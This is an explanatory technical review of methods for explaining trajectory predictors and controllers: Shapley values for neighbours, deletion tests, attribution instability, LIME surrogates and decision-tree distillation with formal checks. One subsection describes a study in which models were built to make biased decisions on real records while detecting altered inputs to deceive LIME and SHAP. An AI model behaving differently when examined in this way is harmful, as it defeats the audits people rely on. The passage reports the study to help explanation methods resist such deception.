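| Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 / 7.49 | 5.22 / 11.18 | 5.97 / 7.19 |

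Removing the other players and the ball raised minADE by 23 per cent for PECNet, 36 per cent for Trajectron++ and 57 per cent for Trajectron++Edge. Real neighbours also scored clearly higher than random ones. Unlike the rise in minADE, this comparison is somewhat biased towards real neighbours, because the score takes the best of several real neighbours but only one random neighbour.

PECNet's final error did not change. PECNet predicts an end point first and then the path towards it, so the other players probably affected only the path.

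A model can score high for neighbours without being much better than one that scores lower. With neighbours, Trajectron++Edge has a minADE less than 2 per cent lower than Trajectron++, but without them it does considerably worse. Its higher social interaction score therefore mostly reflects greater dependence on the other players.

The method can also explain single forecasts. In one basketball scene, the target player's own history accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. In another, during a counter-attack, three other players and the ball improved the forecast, while the target's history contributed relatively little. One player running opposite to the target's true future path made the forecast worse. Single-scene results are probably more useful to an investigator than a dataset average.

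### Evidence from other experiments

Makansi and colleagues retrained Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY without neighbours, because a model trained with neighbours might perform differently from one that never had them. The retrained model's average minADE was 0.30, the same as the original's, and it did slightly better in one of the five scenes. They also replaced the model's link component with one that learns which objects influence each other, but this did not improve the forecasts.

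An earlier experiment with other models had a similar result. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) trained two networks with and without information about neighbours. Both predicted least accurately when given the neighbours' histories. Even the neighbours' true future paths did not improve their predictions, and in one case a network given those paths still predicted a collision. The paper concludes that interactions between pedestrians are either unpredictable or have little effect on the average error.

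Makansi and colleagues compared removal methods in one case, the basketball analysis for Trajectron++Edge. They repeated it with players replaced by random ones from other games, instead of cutting the players' links, and reached the same conclusions.

The ranking of inputs can differ greatly between models and datasets. In *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied much the same method to their own predictor on Waymo's dataset, and included the map and traffic signs (mainly traffic lights). The map ranked first, followed by traffic signs, neighbours and the target's history. They argue that the history is redundant once the model has the map, and that the ranking matches human driving experience.

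There are reasons to doubt this explanation. A map shows where a car can go but not how fast it is moving, so it cannot make the history fully redundant. Liu and colleagues measured the map's contribution by removing it from the input. If the model had never trained on scenes without a map, the map's high value may partly reflect how badly the model handles unfamiliar input. The ranking's match with human experience makes it plausible but is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model.

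### Why basketball is different

Makansi and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between basketball and the common benchmarks. First, interactions are rarer in the benchmarks. Simple extrapolation from past movement can predict most pedestrian scenes well, and the hard scenes where interaction matters are a small minority. Second, the interactions are different in kind. Pedestrians mostly walk towards their destinations and respond to others only to avoid them, whereas basketball players respond to one another throughout the game.

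This is a problem for anyone who uses the averages to judge safety. Suppose that knowing about a neighbour reduces the forecast error by a metre in one scene out of 250 and makes no difference in the rest. The average error then falls by 4 millimetres, which would disappear when the error is given in metres and rounded to two decimal places. But in that one scene, a cyclist might be swerving around a pedestrian into the path of a car. The results therefore show that the models' average accuracy hardly depended on neighbours, but not that the models never used them, although the paper's abstract says that the models are "unable to reason about interactions".

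### Can the values be read as causes?

Neighbours may influence one another's paths even when their Shapley value is near zero. Makansi and colleagues discuss this using Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what all the remaining information allows. For example, a pedestrian's movements Granger-cause a cyclist's if the pedestrian's past movements help predict the cyclist's even when the predictor already has the cyclist's own past and everything else in the scene.

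Reading this as real causation requires three assumptions:

- **Influence takes time.** If two pedestrians step aside for each other between one recorded position and the next, the data cannot show who reacted to whom.
- **There are no hidden common causes.** Two cars may set off together because a light has turned green. If the predictor has no information about the light, one car's movement will help it forecast the other's, although neither car influenced the other.
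- **The prediction is optimal.** The predictor must use all the relevant statistical information in the past data.

The Shapley method is only loosely related to Granger's test. Granger's test compares predictions made with and without a feature, always keeping the other features. Makansi and colleagues use a single trained model and average the feature's effect over combinations of the other inputs. They caution that how much a feature improves a prediction is not always a good measure of how strong a cause it is.

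The third assumption often fails for trained models, because a model may not have learned to use an influence that exists. A near-zero value can therefore mean either that the influence was absent or that the model did not use it, and an engineer needs other evidence about the scene to tell which. For example, if a video clearly shows a cyclist swerving to avoid a pedestrian, but the pedestrian's contribution to the forecast of the swerve is close to zero, the model has failed to use a real influence. A positive value is more informative because it suggests a real influence, provided that the first two assumptions hold.

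The basketball results show that these kinds of model can learn from neighbours, so an inability to do so does not explain the near-zero values. It remains unclear how much of the result is due to the benchmarks, which contain few interactions, and how much to the models, which may have missed the interactions that were there. The models in these tests date from 2020, and newer ones do use neighbours. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all neighbours raised the minADE of two more recent predictors on nuScenes by about 6 and 8 per cent, which suggests that the older models had missed some usable information.

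## Predictors that react to irrelevant road users

Dataset averages like those of Makansi and colleagues measure how much neighbours contribute, but not whether a forecast depends on the relevant ones. A more direct check is to delete a road user that a careful driver would ignore, such as a car in a distant car park, and run the predictor again. If the forecast changes, the predictor was using something irrelevant. An attribution that gave the parked car a high score would then be faithful to a flawed predictor.

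In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues built a large test of this kind, usually known as CausalAgents, from the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

### Deleting what a driver would ignore

Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording vehicle's place. Their instructions were to mark a road user when in doubt, because deleting a relevant one by mistake would spoil the test. A road user stayed in the scene if at least one of the five marked it.

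On average, the labellers marked 13 per cent of the road users in a scene. Of those marked, 24 per cent were chosen by only one of the five labellers, which suggests that relevance is partly a matter of judgement. The marked road users were 28 metres from the vehicle on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Labellers marked a larger share of cyclists than of vehicles or pedestrians, perhaps because many of the vehicles were parked and many of the pedestrians were on pavements.

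Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the unmarked road users and had the predictors forecast the recording vehicle's path again. They still scored the forecasts against the path the vehicle actually took, assuming it would have driven the same way without the deleted road users.

The average error rose only slightly. However, for the predictor MultiPath++, the error fell in 43 per cent of the scenes. Suppose that a deletion raises the error by 0.3 metres in one scene and lowers it by 0.3 metres in another. The average change is zero, although both forecasts moved. Roelofs and colleagues therefore ignored the direction of each change:

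average absolute change = (1/n) Σ | minADE after deletion − minADE before deletion |

where the sum runs over all n scenes. They tested three predictor designs. In this table, "all" means that a version learned to forecast every road user and not just the recording vehicle, and "joint" means that it forecast their paths together. Errors are in metres.

| Predictor | minADE before | minADE after | Average absolute change | Change as share of original minADE |
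|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| SceneTransformer, all | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

Deleting irrelevant road users, which should not have affected the predictions, changed the error by 25 to 38 per cent, whether up or down, but raised the average error by only 2 to 8 per cent. Even the absolute change misses some effects, because the error measure, minADE, counts only the predicted path closest to the one actually taken.

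In most scenes the prediction error changed by less than 10 centimetres, but in some by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as 8 metres. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted that the vehicle might turn right in the middle of a straight road. In another scene, an overtrained version of the same model predicted that the vehicle would slow down, although the road had become emptier.

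Averaged over the six versions, deleting all the unmarked road users changed the error by 0.131 metres, nearly as much as deleting the marked ones (0.145 metres). When the researchers deleted only as many unmarked road users as there were marked ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres. Much of the effect of deleting all the unmarked road users therefore came from removing so many at once, and the predictors were much more sensitive to a typical marked road user than to a typical unmarked one.

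Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. A nearly empty street may be unlike anything in the training data. The predictors may also have learned accidental patterns, such as a link between turning and the number of cars in a distant car park. Or they may infer the road's position from the vehicles on it instead of the map, which would be consistent with the right turn in the middle of a straight road. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the average absolute change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Training on more data also helped.

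### What the labels miss

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) criticises both the labels and how the test uses them. The labels leave out indirect influence. If the recording vehicle was driving behind a queue of five cars, Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front. But that car may be slowing because of the four ahead of it, and deleting those four removes the cause of the slowing.

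The other criticism is that labellers judged road users one at a time, whereas the test deletes them in groups. Suppose two pedestrians are standing side by side in a lane. The vehicle would have to stop for either one alone, so a labeller could regard each as irrelevant, yet deleting both would clear the lane. Labellers were told to mark doubtful cases, so they probably caught many such pairs, but nobody has measured how many they missed.

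Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds so that they could run the same scene with and without a given person, which is impossible on a real street. A simulated pedestrian often took a different path when the researchers removed more than two neighbours, even if each of those neighbours was irrelevant individually.

They then trained six predictors on the simulated scenes and compared how much deleting one neighbour changed the forecast with the deletion's true effect. The errors were 7 to 23 times as large for neighbours with a direct influence as for irrelevant ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the predictors' main weakness is underestimating influence, especially indirect influence, rather than overreacting to irrelevant neighbours.

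This comparison is weaker evidence that the predictors ignore irrelevant neighbours than it appears. The true effect of an irrelevant neighbour is about zero, so a predictor that ignored everyone would have almost no error on irrelevant neighbours and a large error on the others. The simulated pedestrians also had a restricted field of view, which Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge may have produced unnatural paths. Rahimi and colleagues deleted one neighbour at a time, so their result does not contradict the large shifts that Roelofs and colleagues found after deleting most of the road users in a scene.

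Given this criticism, some of the 25 to 38 per cent shift may be a correct response to a scene in which the vehicle really would have driven differently. The figure may therefore overstate how much predictors depend on irrelevant road users. But predicting a turn where there is no junction is a fault, however good the labels are.

A newer test has a similar problem. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on less crowded Waymo scenes, then tested them on the 15 per cent with the most unmarked road users, after deleting those road users. The minADE of four learned predictors was 23 to 35 per cent higher than on scenes like those in training. But minADE also rose by 6 per cent for a simple model that the deletions cannot have affected, because it receives no information about neighbours. This suggests that the crowded scenes were harder to predict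 for other reasons too.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour, using NLL as the measure of accuracy, because deleting a whole group does not show which of its members mattered. They call a neighbour a "Super Agent" if it improves the forecast and a "Confounding Agent" if it makes the forecast worse.

They used these values in an insertion test, which works as follows:

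1. Run the predictor with no neighbours and record the error.
2. Add the neighbour with the most helpful Shapley value and run the predictor again.
3. Keep adding neighbours in order, from the most helpful to the most harmful, and record the error each time.

If a predictor ignored irrelevant neighbours, the error would fall at first and then level off. For QEANet, a predictor tested on nuScenes, it fell while the researchers added a few helpful neighbours and then climbed again as they added the harmful ones. This table gives the minADE at the start of the test, at the lowest point and at the end:

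| Predictor | Dataset | No neighbours | Helpful neighbours only | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

(The figures are averages over five training runs, or three for BeTop, which forecasts two interacting road users together. The two datasets use different time horizons, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

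The helpful neighbours cut QEANet's error by 0.155 metres, and the harmful ones added back 0.092 metres, about three-fifths of the gain. The model used neighbours a good deal, but often in ways that made its predictions worse. An engineer who compared only the first and last columns might miss this, because the net benefit was a modest 0.063 metres.

On Waymo's dataset, by contrast, removing all neighbours raised the error by 28 per cent for MTR and 25 per cent for EDA, so these models benefited much more from neighbours. Harmful neighbours raised their error by only 5 or 6 millimetres, no more than the variation between training runs. BeTop falls in between. According to the paper's abstract, many surrounding road users "degrade prediction accuracy rather than improve it", but the increase in minADE is clear for only three of the five models.

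The size of the dataset may explain part of the difference. The harmful neighbours worsened QEANet's predictions much more in validation scenes than in training scenes, which Jost and colleagues take as a hint of overfitting. A model is less likely to overfit on Waymo's dataset, which has about a hundred times as many scenes as nuScenes. Jost and colleagues trained MTR and EDA on a fifth of those scenes. To save computing time, they limited the Shapley analysis of these two models to scenes with at most 24 neighbours, which excludes the most crowded scenes.

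### Choosing the helpful neighbours with hindsight

The helpful-only column makes it look easier to separate helpful neighbours from unhelpful ones than it is. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the helpful neighbours using the true path, which a predictor on the road does not have.

This selection would produce a gap even if the neighbours' effects were pure chance. Suppose including one neighbour lowers the error by 0.1 metres in half the scenes and raises it by 0.1 metres in the other half, with no pattern. Including it in every scene leaves the average error unchanged. Including it only in the scenes where it turned out to help lowers the average error by 0.05 metres, but no predictor could identify those scenes in advance.

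QEANet's gap of 0.092 metres between using all neighbours and using only the helpful ones therefore overstates how much a better predictor could improve. Some of the gap probably comes from neighbours that the model should have ignored, and some comes from selecting neighbours that helped only by chance. Jost and colleagues do not separate the two. This could be done by adding random neighbours to each scene, as Makansi and colleagues did, and measuring the gap that appears when only those that happened to help are kept.

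The researchers selected neighbours in the same way for training and validation scenes, so hindsight does not easily explain the difference between the two. That comparison is better evidence that QEANet learned patterns that did not hold in new scenes.

### Retraining changes which neighbours help

The random seed of a training run is the number that fixes its random elements, such as the network's starting weights. Engineers often retrain a model with a new seed and get nearly the same accuracy, but the resulting models may still differ.

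Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times with different seeds to check whether the same neighbours improve the forecast in each resulting model. For each neighbour, they calculated the share of the five models whose forecasts it improved. They also ran one trained model five times with different seeds, because its forecasts involve some randomness even after training.

With the single model, most neighbours either helped in all five runs or harmed in all five. But the five separately trained models disagreed almost as much as if chance had decided which neighbours helped. If a separate fair coin toss decided whether each neighbour helped or harmed each model, all five models would agree on a neighbour in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 of cases, or about 6 per cent.

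*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that sampling error in Shapley values can produce different explanations of the same model. The single-model result rules this out as the main cause here, because repeated runs of one model should otherwise have produced different explanations too.

Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's Shapley values with the CausalAgents labels. Neighbours that people had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. The results for unmarked neighbours matched chance. Jost and colleagues conclude that MTR does not prioritise the road users that matter.

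Their own deletion tests suggest that this is too harsh. Deleting the marked road users changed MTR's error by 62 per cent on average, and deleting the unmarked ones changed it by 13 per cent. For EDA the figures were 73 and 17 per cent. Both models were far more sensitive to the relevant minority than to everyone else. The agreement measure misses this difference because it counts only whether a neighbour helped, not how much. Retraining the model can easily switch a neighbour with a tiny effect from helpful to harmful, and such neighbours may account for much of the disagreement.

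The measure also captures a road user's effect on accuracy, not on the predicted path. If a cyclist shifts a van's predicted path to the left in one model and to the right in another, the cyclist may make one prediction more accurate and the other less accurate, although both depend on the cyclist. Attributions for the predicted path might be more stable than attributions for accuracy, but Jost and colleagues did not test this.

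### Evidence from outside traffic

Similar disagreements occur in other kinds of model. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks to classify images and tables of measurements. Within each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training), or all three. They then took pairs of networks with similar accuracy that gave the same answer for an input, and compared which features four attribution methods ranked highest.

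The networks often relied on different features to reach the same answer. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement, while dropout and the order of the data mattered less. On images, these causes differed less in their effects.

Correlated inputs may be part of the reason. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

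- It is faithful, so it reflects what the model uses.
- It is stable, so it survives retraining.
- It is complete, so it ranks every input above or below every other.

In the proof, two inputs carry much the same information. One training run can produce a model that relies mostly on the first input, and another can produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the second. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model must reverse the order of the two inputs from one model to the other, so it is not stable. Neighbours in traffic often carry overlapping information, so this may explain why the QEANet models disagree, but Caraker and colleagues did not test trajectory predictors.

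Averaging attributions across many models makes the ranking of inputs stable. Caraker and colleagues recommend using at least 25 models, although some inputs end up tied. The average helps an engineer who wants to know which inputs are generally useful for a task, but it is less useful to a crash investigator because it may not describe the particular model the car was running.

### Explaining one version and shipping another

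Suppose an engineer analyses a predictor and finds that its forecasts for vans near junctions depend on the cyclists beside them, as they should. The company then retrains the model on the same data with a new seed, confirms that minADE has not changed, and installs the new version in its cars. The engineer's finding may no longer hold, because the new version could be equally accurate on average but depend on parked cars in the scenes where the old one depended on cyclists.

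To explain a prediction, the engineer therefore has to analyse the exact weights that run in the car, and repeat the analysis after every retraining. The company should also keep the weights of every version it has used on the road, because an investigator who analyses a later version than the one involved in a crash may find a cause that played no part in it.

The instability may be smaller when a company continues training from the previous version's weights instead of starting from scratch. Apicella and colleagues found that starting weights matter most on tables of measurements, which suggests this, but neither they nor Jost and colleagues tested successive versions of a driving model.

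Apicella and colleagues also recommend training several models and reporting how much their attributions vary. For a predictor, the engineer could flag scenes where equally accurate models depend on different neighbours. These scenes are worth inspecting because the training data evidently did not determine which neighbours the model should use.

### A filter for neighbour information

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of harmful neighbours with a conditional information bottleneck. This component sits between the part of the network that encodes the neighbours and the part that combines them with the target and the road. It compresses the information about neighbours, and training penalises it for everything it lets through, so information is worth passing on only if it improves the forecast by more than the penalty.

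In symbols, training minimises

loss = −I(Y; T | H) + β I(R; T | H)

where R is the information about neighbouring road users, T is the compressed version, H is the target's own history and Y is its future path. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, here when H is already known. The first term rewards information that helps to predict the path, and the second charges for information kept about neighbours. A larger β makes the filter stricter. The method needs no human labels, because the recorded paths provide the only feedback.

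The results were mixed:

| Predictor | minADE without the filter | minADE with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 |

(MTR and EDA have lower errors here than in the insertion test because these figures cover all validation scenes, not just those with at most 24 neighbours.)

The filter made three predictors 1 to 2 per cent more accurate and the other two 3 to 4 per cent less accurate. The gain for QEANet was about as large as the variation between training runs. The gain was similar with and without neighbours in the input, so it did not come from better use of neighbours.

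The benefits for robustness were more consistent. When the researchers added noise to the recorded positions, LAformer's error changed by about a third as much as before. Deleting unmarked road users changed MTR's error by 11.6 per cent instead of 12.7, and EDA's by 14.8 per cent instead of 17.0. But both models also became less sensitive to the deletion of marked road users. A filter that had learned which neighbours matter should reduce the model's dependence only on the irrelevant ones, so the results look more like a general reduction in sensitivity.

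Jost and colleagues found one sign of better selection. Among the marked neighbours that helped in all five retrained versions of MTR, the average benefit was several times larger with the filter. But the number of marked neighbours that helped did not rise, and the retrained models still disagreed about which neighbours were useful. The researchers acknowledge that the filter does not improve the models' ability to tell relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

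Rahimi and colleagues try to teach that distinction directly. They train the network on simulated scenes, where they know each neighbour's true effect, so that deleting a more influential neighbour changes the network's internal summary of the scene more than deleting a less influential one. The network learns to forecast real pedestrians at the same time. On the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings, this training reduced the average error of a predictor called AutoBots from 0.517 to 0.494 metres. In simulated scenes, it also brought the estimated effects of neighbours closer to the true ones, although substantial errors remained. Rahimi and colleagues doubt that such training alone can solve the problem in complex scenes.

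## Surrogate models: simple copies of a controller or predictor

A feature attribution can show that a cyclist contributed to a car's braking, but an engineer can't use it to calculate how hard the car would brake if the cyclist were five metres closer. A surrogate model can estimate this because it produces its own outputs, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the surrogate matches the original controller or predictor. A surrogate fitted near a single case is called local.

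### Fitting a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a widely used local method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the original model as a black box and works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by changing measurements slightly or removing words from a text.
2. Run the original model on each copy and record its output.
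3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original input.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few inputs so that a person can read it.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to set a strict limit on the number of inputs in g.

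A local surrogate can reveal a fault in a model that scores well on tests. One text classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99 per cent of the posts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism group.

### The range of samples changes the explanation

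Suppose a car's braking model depends only on the gap to the vehicle in front. Beyond 20 metres the car does not brake, and below that it brakes at 0.5 × (20 − gap) m/s². To explain the model's output at a gap of 22 metres, an engineer samples gaps of 16, 19, 22, 25 and 28 metres. The model's outputs are 2, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 m/s².

The average gap is 22 metres and the average braking is 0.5 m/s². With equal weights, the slope of the best-fitting line is

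Σ (gap − 22)(braking − 0.5) / Σ (gap − 22)² = −13.5 / 90 = −0.15

and the line is braking = 3.8 − 0.15 × gap. It correctly indicates that the car brakes harder at shorter gaps. But at 8 metres it gives 2.6 m/s², while the model gives 6. It also hides the threshold at 20 metres, which is probably what the engineer most needs to know.

Other samples and weights give other slopes for the same model:

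| Samples | Slope of the line |
|---|---|
| Five gaps from 16 to 28 m, equal weights | −0.15 |
| The same five gaps, LIME weights centred on 22 m with σ = 3 m | −0.10 |
| Gaps between 21 and 23 m only | 0 |
| Gaps between 14 and 18 m only | −0.50 |

With samples only between 21 and 23 metres, the gap appears not to matter. This is true within that range, but it would be dangerous to assume the same just outside it, where the gap does matter.

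Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not explain a model that bends sharply near the case in question. They suggest measuring how well the line fits its samples and showing the result to the user. In the braking example, this check would cast doubt on the line through the five gaps, which misses the model's output by up to 0.6 m/s², but not on the flat line, which fits its own samples perfectly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Fitting lines over several ranges and checking whether they agree is a sensible precaution.

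### Altered inputs that could never occur

Trajectory predictors add a further difficulty because their inputs are sequences. Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second and the predictor receives its position ten times a second. If LIME moves one position forward by a metre, the car appears to cover two metres in a tenth of a second and none in the next. Its speed drops from 20 metres per second to zero, a deceleration of 200 m/s², or about 20 times the acceleration of gravity.

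No car can move this way, so the predictor has never trained on anything like it, and its forecast may be almost arbitrary. A surrogate fitted to many such forecasts would describe how the predictor reacts to impossible movements, rather than to the real ones the engineer wants to understand.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) of Nvidia try to avoid this problem in *NVExplain*, a method for explaining time-series forecasts. They alter a history in two ways. Block-bootstrap resampling builds a new history from blocks of consecutive readings, which preserves the short-term patterns within each block. The other step treats the history as a sum of waves of different frequencies and changes the waves' sizes, which preserves repeating cycles such as the seasons.

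They also change how LIME measures closeness. Two histories count as close if the model's internal representations of them are close, even if the raw readings differ. The method then fits a separate sparse linear model for each step of the forecast, because the readings that matter for the next step may not matter for a later one.

The surrogate is an optional last stage. Before it, the method scores past readings by how much the model's internal representation changes from one moment to the next. To test both versions, the researchers replaced the readings that an explanation ranked highest with the dataset's average. A forecast step passed if this changed the forecast by a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked readings did. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed:

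| Data | Scores alone | With the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial monitoring | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| Illness | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 96.3 | 72.1 |

The surrogate lowered the pass rate on all four datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that a linear model cannot approximate strongly non-linear forecasts. This is the same problem as in the braking example, and using realistic samples does not fix it.

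The experiment did not compare realistic alterations with unrealistic ones in the same method, so it does not show how much the realistic ones helped. The test also replaced some readings in a history with an average, which creates the kind of unrealistic history that the method is meant to avoid. None of the data came from vehicles. Blocks of vehicle positions from different moments would not join up, so an engineer would probably have to resample speeds or accelerations instead.

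### A model that behaves differently when examined

Unrealistic samples also let people deliberately deceive an explanation method, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated. SHAP is a popular tool that estimates Shapley values, also by running a model on altered inputs.

They built each model from three parts. The first made biased decisions, such as predicting purely from a defendant's race whether they would reoffend. The second made harmless decisions using an irrelevant feature. The third was a detector trained to distinguish real records from altered ones. The model used the biased part when the detector classified a record as real, and the harmless part otherwise.

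On records of defendants in Florida, the version designed to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased part for every real record in the test set, yet LIME always ranked the irrelevant feature first. SHAP was harder to fool. The version designed for it made the same decision as the biased part on 91 per cent of real records, and SHAP ranked the irrelevant feature first, instead of race, in 84 per cent of cases.

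A dishonest supplier could in principle build a braking model that ignores cyclists on real roads but reacts to them in altered scenes. Slack and colleagues did not test driving models, but their method depends only on telling altered inputs from real ones. When their detector could not tell them apart, both LIME and SHAP ranked race as the most important feature. More realistic alterations should therefore make this deception harder.

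The weakness also affects honest suppliers. A network can respond differently to strange inputs even if nobody designed it to, and a surrogate fitted to those responses would mislead in much the same way.

### Copying a whole controller

A local surrogate explains one decision at a time. An engineer can get a readable copy of a whole controller by training a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the gap below 12 metres?", that leads to an action.

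Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed a method called VIPER for this purpose in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The originals are mostly neural networks that have learned by trial and error to earn rewards. The method works like this:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Draw a sample of the records that favours situations where a mistake would be costly, and fit a decision tree to it.
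3. Let the tree control the system. Record the situations it gets into, and label each one with the action the network would have chosen.
4. Add these to the earlier records and fit a new tree as before.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the tree that performs best.

The tree has to act for itself because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach. A good lane-keeping network stays near the middle of the lane, so its records contain few examples of recovering from the edge. A tree trained only on those records may drift to the edge and then fail to steer back.

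The cost of a mistake comes from the network's estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. VIPER samples each situation in proportion to

cost(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, worst action)

Suppose that on an empty road, the estimate is 10 for keeping speed and 9 for braking. With a pedestrian ahead, it is −92 for keeping speed and 8 for braking. The differences between the two actions are 1 and 100, so if both situations occur equally often in the records, the tree trains on the pedestrian situation 100 times as often. This helps with rare events, such as hard braking that happens in only one moment out of a hundred.

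The weighting also made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points) to play the video game Pong perfectly, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967. According to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), most methods for copying controllers are still based only on how closely the copy's behaviour matches the original's, not on the value of actions.

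### Proofs about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them exhaustively. Each branch is a set of simple inequalities, and a solver can search all of them for a case that breaks a given rule. If no such case exists, the rule always holds, including in situations no one has tested.

| Task | What they proved |
|---|---|
| Atari Pong, played from seven measurements instead of pixels | In each of five random situations, small enough changes to the measurements do not change the tree's action |
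| A simplified Pong with one paddle | The paddle never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Moving a cart while keeping a pole on it upright | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps, under a linear approximation of the physics |
| Balancing the pole in one place | The system returns to balance from any starting point close enough to it, under a more detailed approximation |

In simplified Pong, the 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver still found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle wavers and may miss it. Adding one question to the top of the tree fixed this, and the solver then confirmed that the paddle would never miss. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked.

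In the balancing task, the network earned a perfect score by keeping the pole from falling, but neither it nor the tree copied from it reliably settled into balance. For the proof, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a controller from conventional control theory instead.

Similar checks are much slower for networks. Calculating how much the Pong measurements must change to alter the tree's action took less than three seconds per situation. For a network trained on the same game, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of the five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

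These tasks are far simpler than driving. Bastani and colleagues also copied a controller for a simulated running robot into a tree of 9,757 nodes, which scored about 4 per cent lower than the network. They report no proof about that tree, and it is too large for anyone to read as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

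### A copy that matches 97.9 per cent of decisions

More recently, Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained networks to steer five simulated drones around a 20-by-20 grid. The drones send each other coded messages and work together to capture three targets. Farooq and Iqbal then fitted a decision tree to each drone's network.

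On decisions held back for testing, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. With only the networks' raw observations as input, they matched 78.2 per cent of decisions. The improvement came from features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. Each tree had about 1,800 questions. For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal recommend reading only the small parts of a tree, 8 to 15 nodes each, that lead to likely collisions.

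They translated the trees into a form that software could check and tested 18 requirements. Sixteen held, including all five safety requirements. The estimated probability of a collision during a flight was 0.3 per cent, below the 1 per cent limit.

It is harder to say what this means for the networks. A flight lasts up to 200 steps, so a disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent amounts to about four different decisions per drone in a full-length flight. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit:

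collision probability of the network ≤ collision probability of the tree + (number of steps × disagreement rate)

With these figures, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative, as they acknowledge. To guarantee that the network's probability stays below 1 per cent, the trees would have to match at least 99.9965 per cent of its decisions.

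They therefore simulated 10,000 flights with the original networks. Collisions occurred in 0.2 per cent, close to the trees' estimate. One likely reason is that only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. The trees were less accurate about success, giving a 43.8 per cent chance of capturing all the targets, whereas the networks did so in 48.2 per cent of flights. The simulation is thus the best evidence that the networks are safe, and the researchers could have run it without the trees.

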